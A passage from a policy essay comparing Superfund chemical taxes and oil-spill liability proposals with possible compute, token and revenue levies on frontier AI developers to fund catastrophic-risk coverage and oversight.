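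Sigman compared factories' reports to EPA across states with different tax rates. She also accounted for taxes in neighbouring states, since companies can send waste across a border. In the earlier version, which covers 1987 to 1989, she found that higher taxes slightly reduced the amount of solvent waste and had a clearer effect on what companies did with it. Where federal rules still allowed burial, companies in states that taxed it more heavily buried less of their waste.

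The published article adds a year of data and reports that a 1% rise in the cost of incineration may cut the amount of waste by more than 1%. The two findings are compatible because most of the taxes were tiny. Incinerating a ton of this waste could cost $670 in 1987, and the average state tax of $5 added less than 1%. If every 1% rise in cost cut waste by 2%, that tax would have cut waste by about 1.5%. The average tax on burial was $13, or about 10% of the cost of burial.

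Waste disposal appeared to change more in New York, which raised its tax on burial from $12 to $27 a ton in June 1985. According to a 1990 study by Deyle and Bretschneider that Sigman cites, the hazardous waste that companies sent for treatment or disposal in the state fell from more than 1,550 metric tons a week to about 1,400. Burial fell sharply, while incineration and recycling rose. But new state and federal limits on burying liquid waste took effect at around the same time, so it is not known how much of the change the tax caused.

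Later work casts doubt on even the small effects. According to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, a research organisation, a study by Gerking found that companies' decisions about solvent waste did not respond to state tax rates between 1988 and 1990, years that overlap with Sigman's. Comparisons between states can mislead if those with high taxes also differ in other ways, such as how strictly they inspect factories. Sigman checked one such difference and found almost no link between a state's tax rate and its number of Superfund sites.

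Gerking also found that disposal of these solvents fell by 96% between 1988 and 2004, as companies switched to water-based cleaners and recycled more. That change was so large that he could not identify any separate effect of the taxes.

The waste taxes were a weak test of risk-related charges because a $5 tax on a $670 service gives a company little reason to change anything. In Michigan, by contrast, owners of the worst tanks faced premiums several times those for new tanks, or could not get cover from some insurers. The two cases suggest that the difference in charges between high and low risks has to be large relative to the cost of precautions before its effect is easy to see.

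### Charging for harm beyond a firm's means

Insurers could price the risk of leaks at petrol stations because leaks are common and a typical cleanup costs a modest sum. Deepwater drilling rarely causes disasters, but one could cost more than almost any company owns. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) proposed in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes* to address this risk with two tiers, one of liability and one of tax.

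The first tier places strict liability, without a legal cap, on the single company that owns the lease and runs the well. That company can recover money from its contractors if their contracts allow it, so it has reason to choose and monitor them carefully. Before drilling, it must show that it could pay for a disaster the size of Deepwater Horizon from its own assets, insurance and payments due from partners. The authors suggest requiring $20 billion.

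The second tier is a tax on the expected harm beyond what the company could pay. To calculate that harm, the government would multiply the probability of each possible spill by the part of its cost that the company could not pay, then add up the results.

Suppose a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion spill and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $60 billion one. A company with $20 billion could pay for the smaller spill but would leave $40 billion of the larger one unpaid. Its tax would be $40 billion ÷ 10,000, or $4 million a year. The government would keep the money to pay for harm that companies could not cover.

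As in the solvent example, the tax charges only for the share of the expected cost that liability doesn't cover. The company faces the full expected cost of its drilling, partly as possible liability and partly as tax, without paying twice for the same harm.

The financial requirement would shut many small companies out of deepwater drilling. The authors accept this and see no sound reason to let a firm risk a catastrophe it could not pay for. They acknowledge that removing the liability cap may make insurance harder to find, which would exclude more firms.

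### What the tax would need to know

The tax is harder to put into practice than liability. Setting it requires estimating the probability and cost of every serious spill that might happen, including kinds that have never occurred, whereas liability only requires measuring the damage after a spill. Viscusi and Zeckhauser make liability the core of their proposal because they recognise this difficulty.

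If the real probability of the $60 billion spill were 1 in 2,000, the right tax would be $20 million a year instead of $4 million. Decades of records from a few thousand wells might not be enough to tell the two probabilities apart.

Disaster losses also tend to have "fat tails", meaning that extreme events are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The worst loss on record may be several times the second worst. Suppose the well also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. That adds $4.8 million to the tax, more than the original $4 million, even though the disaster is only one-tenth as likely as the $60 billion spill. According to the paper, public insurance schemes often charge far too little because they overlook such events.

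To encourage safety, the tax also has to fall when a company lowers its risk. If officials set one rate for all deepwater wells, the tax would no more affect how much care each company takes than a flat levy does. To tie the tax to each company's risk, someone would have to estimate how much a better valve or a slower drilling schedule changes the very small probability of a spill.

This fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that regulators can judge the safety of drilling, because the companies know far more and pay experts more than the government can. Officials who can't write good safety rules for a well would probably struggle to price its risk too. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser also say that regulators can learn something from smaller accidents. Before 2010, BP had a refinery explosion that killed 15 workers and a major spill from a corroded pipeline in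 Alaska. A tax that rose with a company's accident record would be crude, but the solvent example shows that a crude discount can be enough when liability provides most of the incentive to be careful.

How strongly liability encourages precaution depends on how much of the expected harm comes from rare, very large spills. The first two spills alone account for $16 million a year in expected harm from the well, and the company would pay $12 million of it, or 75%. Including the $500 billion disaster lowers its share to 58%. The company would pay 4% of the harm from that disaster, so almost all of the incentive to take a precaution that prevents only that disaster would have to come from the tax.

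A government can sometimes get companies to supply the missing information. Sweden taxes large heat and power plants on their emissions of nitrogen oxides. As Fullerton and colleagues describe the tax, a plant without measuring equipment pays on an assumed emission rate that is higher than most plants' real rate, so clean plants have reason to install a meter. A government could similarly charge a drilling company a high default tax until it proved that its well was safer. This would work less well for drilling, because a company can measure what a chimney emits but can't use years without a blowout to prove that the yearly chance of one is 1 in 10,000.

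## What the taxes suggest for levies on frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like deepwater drillers, they could cause a disaster that costs more than they own, and there have been too few accidents to estimate how likely a disaster is. A few writers have proposed charging developers for this risk. Members of Congress have proposed many more taxes on AI, but mainly to support displaced workers, cover the costs of data centres or give the public a share of the profits.

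### Charging for catastrophe

The proposal in *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) borrows Superfund's name but has little in common with Superfund's tax. It is modeled on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which makes companies that emitted very large amounts of greenhouse gas over about twenty years pay for climate damage. Under an AI version, nobody would pay until the harm had happened. A state could bill developers after a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, or large employers after they had replaced many workers with AI.

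This is closer to CERCLA's liability rules than to the 1980 excise tax, and it shares their weakness, since a bankrupt developer can't pay. Officials would also have to work out who caused which harm. Frazier calls this "a big if", though he thinks it may be easier than it looks because a handful of companies make the leading models. Suppose cyberattacks cost a state $500 million and investigators trace a fifth of the damage to AI. If the state divided that $100 million among developers by number of users, a company whose model refused to help the attackers could owe more than the company whose model helped them.

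*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes collecting the money before a disaster happens. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, the process in which a model learns from data. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million if experts put the chance that a run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, and $500 million if they put it at 1 in 2,000.

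Trout would get these probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which rewards honesty as long as most other respondents are honest. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. The survey could reveal what experts privately know, but it wouldn't help where none of them know the probability. If most experts shared a mistaken belief, the method would reward them for reporting it.

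The fees would go towards safety research, and the government would add the most to projects that many developers support. That spending might prevent a disaster, but it would leave no reserve for victims, so the government would have to compensate them from other funds.

Trout criticises the fees that nuclear plant operators paid for a similar government guarantee. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so once operators had chosen a plant's size, the fees gave them no reason to take more care. His own fee could have the same fault. One of his sample survey questions is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power, which would produce the same fee for careful and careless developers. To reward care, the survey would have to include questions about each company's precautions.

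*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, its competitors should pay the remainder. Suppose the damage is $200 billion and the company responsible can pay $80 billion. The other firms would owe the remaining $120 billion, and a firm with a quarter of their combined measured risk would pay $30 billion. Friedman hopes this would lead companies to watch each other and share safety tools.

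He suggests measuring risk by computing power, parameter count, and AI revenue, all of which mainly measure a company's size. A developer that doubled its security staff would not lower its share, so companies would have more reason to monitor their competitors than to improve their own safety. A disaster might also ruin confidence in the whole industry and leave the other companies unable to pay.

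A private alternative is the catastrophe bond, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes to adapt from hurricane insurance. Investors put up money that they lose if a specified disaster happens, and the developer pays them for taking the risk. Developers that score better on an independent safety index would pay less. The article estimates that five companies each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first. That is less than 1% of what BP and its partners paid after Deepwater Horizon.

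The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, relies on liability alone. It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for disasters, such as one that kills 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Several companies that contributed to the same model could each owe the full amount, as under CERCLA. The bill creates no fund, so if those companies went bankrupt, victims could recover only from the companies' remaining assets.

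### Taxes for other purposes

Ramzanali's aims in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) are to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, cover the costs that data centres impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit corporate power. They do not include paying for a catastrophe. The main federal proposals have similar aims. The table draws on *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy), and *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

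| Proposed by | Charge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more; rates rise with unemployment | Public jobs |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | One-time tax of 50%, paid in company stock | Public ownership and payments to Americans |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 3% of revenue from the use of models | Redistribution |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Tax on data centres' gross receipts, rate undecided | Help for displaced workers |
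| Rep. Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres | Housing, public lands, waste cleanup and infrastructure |
| Rep. Pramila Jayapal | Fees for a federal licence to operate | A regulator for AI companies |

Jayapal's fees come closest to a safety levy, but they would pay for supervision, not damage. Her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also include catastrophic risk among the harms that might justify a tax. They give three reasons to tax AI: to pay for oversight, to discourage harmful activity, and to redistribute its costs and gains.

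Sanders's plan would create by far the largest fund. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* cites an estimate that the public's half of the shares would be worth $7 trillion. But AI shares would be a poor reserve against an AI disaster, because their price would probably collapse just when the government needed to sell them. By contrast, the oil spill fund's balance doesn't shrink when an oil company fails. Sanders's plan might do more to prevent disasters, since it would give the public seats on company boards.

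Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Wyden is due to become chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) also describes a proposal by Senator Ruben Gallego for a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) suggests that Congress may find it easier to end existing tax breaks than to pass Wyden's new tax. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that lawmakers are handling safety in separate bills, which would require developers to adopt risk management plans. A federal AI tax could therefore pass without addressing catastrophic risk.

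### Taxing computing power

A levy on developers could depend on the computing power they use for training, the tokens they sell or their revenue. Training compute is the closest equivalent to a chemical feedstock, because it is an early input to production that few companies use on a large scale. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic calculation. The Future of Life Institute's bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ of them.

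A compute tax would apply before a model's release, and it would also cover models that the developer gives away. But compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. If the levy were $10 million for every 10²⁶ operations, a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with half as many would pay half the tax, though the model would be just as dangerous. Trout proposes multiplying the number of operations by an official estimate of how efficiently developers use them. Officials would have to keep revising that estimate, and they would know less about that efficiency than developers do.

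*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses a tax on operations as a way to make AI more efficient. That makes sense for saving electricity, but it could be counterproductive for safety. A tax on compute gives developers another reason to look for ways to build powerful models with less of it, and a company below the threshold could later use those methods to build a dangerous model without paying the tax.

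### Taxing tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Many developers already charge customers by the million tokens, so a tax per token would resemble the tax per barrel. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. The table applies that upper limit and a one-cent levy to three prices.

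| Price per million tokens | Levy of 1 cent, as a share of the price | Levy of 50 cents, as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| $1 | 1% | 50% |
| 7 cents | 14% | 714% |

If the price of a model fell from $20 to 7 cents, a one-cent levy would rise from 0.05% of the price to about 14% without any vote in Congress. The opposite happened to Superfund's chemical tax, which shrank relative to prices because its rates stayed fixed while prices rose. A fixed token levy would also take the largest share of the price from the cheapest models, which are often smaller and less capable. Casar's 2% of token value avoids both problems, since it would come to 40 cents on a $20 price and 0.14 cents on a 7-cent price.

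A token is also a much less definite unit than a barrel or a ton. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on how the developer's software divides up the text. If one company's software splits a document into 100 tokens and another's into 80, the second company would owe 20% less tax for processing the same document. A developer could also misreport the count, because customers can't see everything a model does to produce an answer. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud computing companies check the count, though they acknowledge that parts of this audit still need technical research.

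They designed their tax for economic risks such as lost wages and falling government revenue, so they would exempt sales to businesses. If the tax were meant to cover catastrophic risk, that exemption would leave out sales to companies that give AI systems access to important computer networks. Cuban would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. This would protect small developers, but a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and nobody would have paid the levy on it.

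### Taxing revenue

A tax on revenue avoids the problem of defining a token, and its receipts rise and fall with prices. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. A 1% levy on the combined total of about $135 billion would raise about $1.35 billion a year, close to the $1.44 billion in tax receipts that Superfund could spend in fiscal 2024. In the early 1990s the Superfund taxes raised less than that a year from almost 800 oil and chemical companies.

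The $135 billion is an unaudited figure for annualised revenue, which is usually calculated by assuming that sales in a recent month or quarter will continue at the same pace for a year. That assumption can be badly wrong for companies growing this fast. The chemical tax raised less than half of what was first forecast, which is a reason not to plan a budget around such a figure.

The tax also requires a definition of AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell AI, but Google also uses it in products such as search, where customers may not pay for it separately. Faivre and Cen describe the same problem for electricity, because part of a data centre's power may go to search results that later help to train a model. A company with several businesses could try to label its AI income as something else. Casar's bill covers some transactions between related companies, which should make this harder.

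Unlike a tax on profits, a tax on revenue would reach developers that are losing money. Ramzanali says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, count this among the advantages of excise taxes in general, along with their ability to reach tax-exempt organisations. However, a high rate could put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

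A levy on revenue or tokens would not capture the risk from a model that a company has not yet sold. If the model caused a disaster during testing, its developer might have paid nothing on it under either levy. Of the three bases, only compute would have been taxed by then. For raising money, though, a percentage of revenue is probably the best choice, because it requires the fewest technical judgements.

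### Where the comparison helps

Frontier AI has even fewer potential taxpayers than the oil and chemical industries, so a levy would be cheap to collect. The small number also weakens the old argument that there are too many companies to inspect, because a government could afford to examine five AI developers closely. It would be harder to know what to look for and how much each precaution lowers the risk.

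Having few payers is a disadvantage, however, for a fund that has to cover losses. If one of five equal contributors caused a disaster and went bankrupt, the fund would lose a fifth of its income just as the claims arrived. The bankruptcy of one chemical company would have little effect on Superfund's revenue.

The judgment-proof problem also applies to AI developers, which could cause more damage than they can pay for. For scale, Friedman cites $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and a $16 trillion cost to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. Investors may value a leading developer at around $1 trillion, but much of that value depends on future profits. A disaster could wipe out those profits and leave the company with far less money for its victims than its share price had suggested.

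AI also resembles hazardous waste in the lack of data for estimating risk. According to AI Frontiers, insurers normally need a stable record of past losses to set a price, and no such record exists for AI. A flat levy would let the government start collecting money before anyone could estimate each company's risk, as Congress did with hazardous waste.

### Where the comparison fails

A flat tax suited Superfund's backlog of old sites because the pollution had already happened. Frontier AI has no comparable backlog of damage. People have already sued developers over chatbots that they say encouraged suicide, but those companies still exist and can pay. A levy for catastrophic risk would almost entirely cover future harm, which the behaviour of the companies paying it could still affect.

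The oil spill fund is a better model in this respect, because Congress set it up for future spills. But it pays for many ordinary spills, so it is useful even if a huge one never occurs. An AI fund might go years without a claim, and critics could then cite its growing balance as a reason to end the tax.

When a claim did arrive, it might be much larger than the fund. The table shows how long a 1% levy on $135 billion would take to cover three past disasters if the fund spent nothing and earned no interest.

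| Disaster | Cost | Years of levy |
|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | $67 billion | 50 |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 93 |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US cost | $16 trillion | About 11,900 |

If AI revenue grew tenfold, the levy could cover another Katrina in a little over nine years, but covering a pandemic would still take almost 1,200. Even a 100% tax on today's revenue would take about 119 years to raise $16 trillion. If a disaster killed most of humanity, the size of the fund would not matter. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such a risk.

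The money could do much more if the government spent it on prevention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI was about $50 million in 2020. The levy would raise 27 times that amount every year, although spending on safety has grown since then. The paper also calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid the risk of extinction, even at the low end of AI experts' risk estimates. But that calculation assumes the spending would eliminate the risk, and no known program is certain to do that. The result is a reason to value prevention highly, but it does not show that any particular budget would work.

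AI production is also easier to move than oil refining. Leddy quotes researchers at the Tax Foundation who warn that two proposals to end tax breaks for American data centres could drive investment overseas. A levy on sales to American customers would avoid much of this problem, because a developer would owe it wherever its computers were. The Superfund taxes cover imported chemicals for the same reason. A levy on sales to foreign customers would be harder to defend, both because of competition and because the Constitution's ban on export taxes might apply.

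Taxing sales to Americans would still leave gaps, because a model trained and sold abroad could cause damage in the United States without having been taxed. The oil spill fund already has a gap like this, since it covers spills of oil-sands crude, which isn't taxed. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the worst AI disasters would be more than any one country could handle. She examines international compensation funds as an alternative but doubts that countries competing over AI would cooperate enough to create them.

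The most serious difference is that the volume of AI use is a poor measure of its danger. A company that ships twice as much oil in the same kind of tankers should expect roughly twice as many spills. But a billion AI answers to customers' questions about refunds may be nearly harmless, while one set of instructions for making a virus could contribute to a pandemic. A tax that reduced the number of tokens by 10% might not reduce catastrophic risk at all if the only questions people stopped asking were harmless ones.

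### The case for starting with a flat levy

Congress could introduce a flat levy quickly. Faivre and Cen note that companies already know how to file tax returns and the government has auditors to check them. Tax legislation can also pass the Senate with a simple majority under the budget rules, while most other bills can need 60 votes. Supporters revived Superfund's petroleum tax in 2022 with no votes to spare, so the lower threshold could decide whether a levy passes.

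The levy could pay for inspectors, independent tests of new models and an emergency team for smaller accidents. Even if the fund couldn't cover a pandemic, it might pay to restore a hospital's computers after an AI-assisted attack. It would help to decide in advance who could spend the money and which losses qualified. Congress didn't decide this for the oil spill fund until almost four years after creating it.

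A flat levy could also help produce the information needed to design a better one. Congress could make developers report serious accidents, near misses and the results of safety tests, and use part of the revenue to check those reports. It could then introduce discounts for precautions that appeared to work. This is a stronger argument for a flat levy than the claim that it makes developers pay for the danger they create, which it does only very roughly.

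Congress has not taken that second step with Superfund's chemical tax in more than forty years. A law could discourage delay by making any developer without an approved safety audit pay double after a set date. Developers would then have a reason to help create a workable audit, but also to lobby for an easy one.

### Why it might buy little safety

At a flat rate of 1%, a company with $70 billion in revenue would owe $700 million however thoroughly it tested its models. If it passed the whole tax on to customers and they bought 1% less for every 1% rise in price, its sales would fall by about 1%. Risk could fall by even less, because it depends so weakly on sales.

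The levy could make safety worse if paying it gave developers protection from liability. A company that had paid into a fund might argue that the fund should cover its accidents, and the government has accepted similar bargains for nuclear plants and, briefly, for buried waste. If the price of that protection were flat, the most reckless developer would benefit most. Congress could avoid this by keeping developers fully liable and letting the fund recover its costs from them.

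Supporters can reply that the levy would improve safety through what it funded. That is plausible, because $1.35 billion a year could pay for a large regulator. But Congress could cut the regulator's ordinary budget as the levy came in, as it has cut Superfund's, and inspectors would achieve little without the legal power to stop a dangerous release. Spending on testing would also help only if the tests were good, and developers may learn to pass them without making their models safer.

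A discount would address the incentive problem more directly. Suppose the company with $70 billion in revenue could cut its levy by a quarter if it passed a demanding security audit. It would save $175 million a year, so it would probably spend $100 million on extra security to qualify. As in the solvent example, officials wouldn't need to measure the risk exactly.

The same discount would do much less to persuade a company to delay a new model. If the release would raise the company's revenue by 10%, waiting three months for more tests would cost it $1.75 billion in sales, ten times the discount. A company that feared losing customers permanently to a competitor would put the cost even higher. To get companies to wait, the government would need either a far larger charge or a rule against releasing a model until it had passed the tests.
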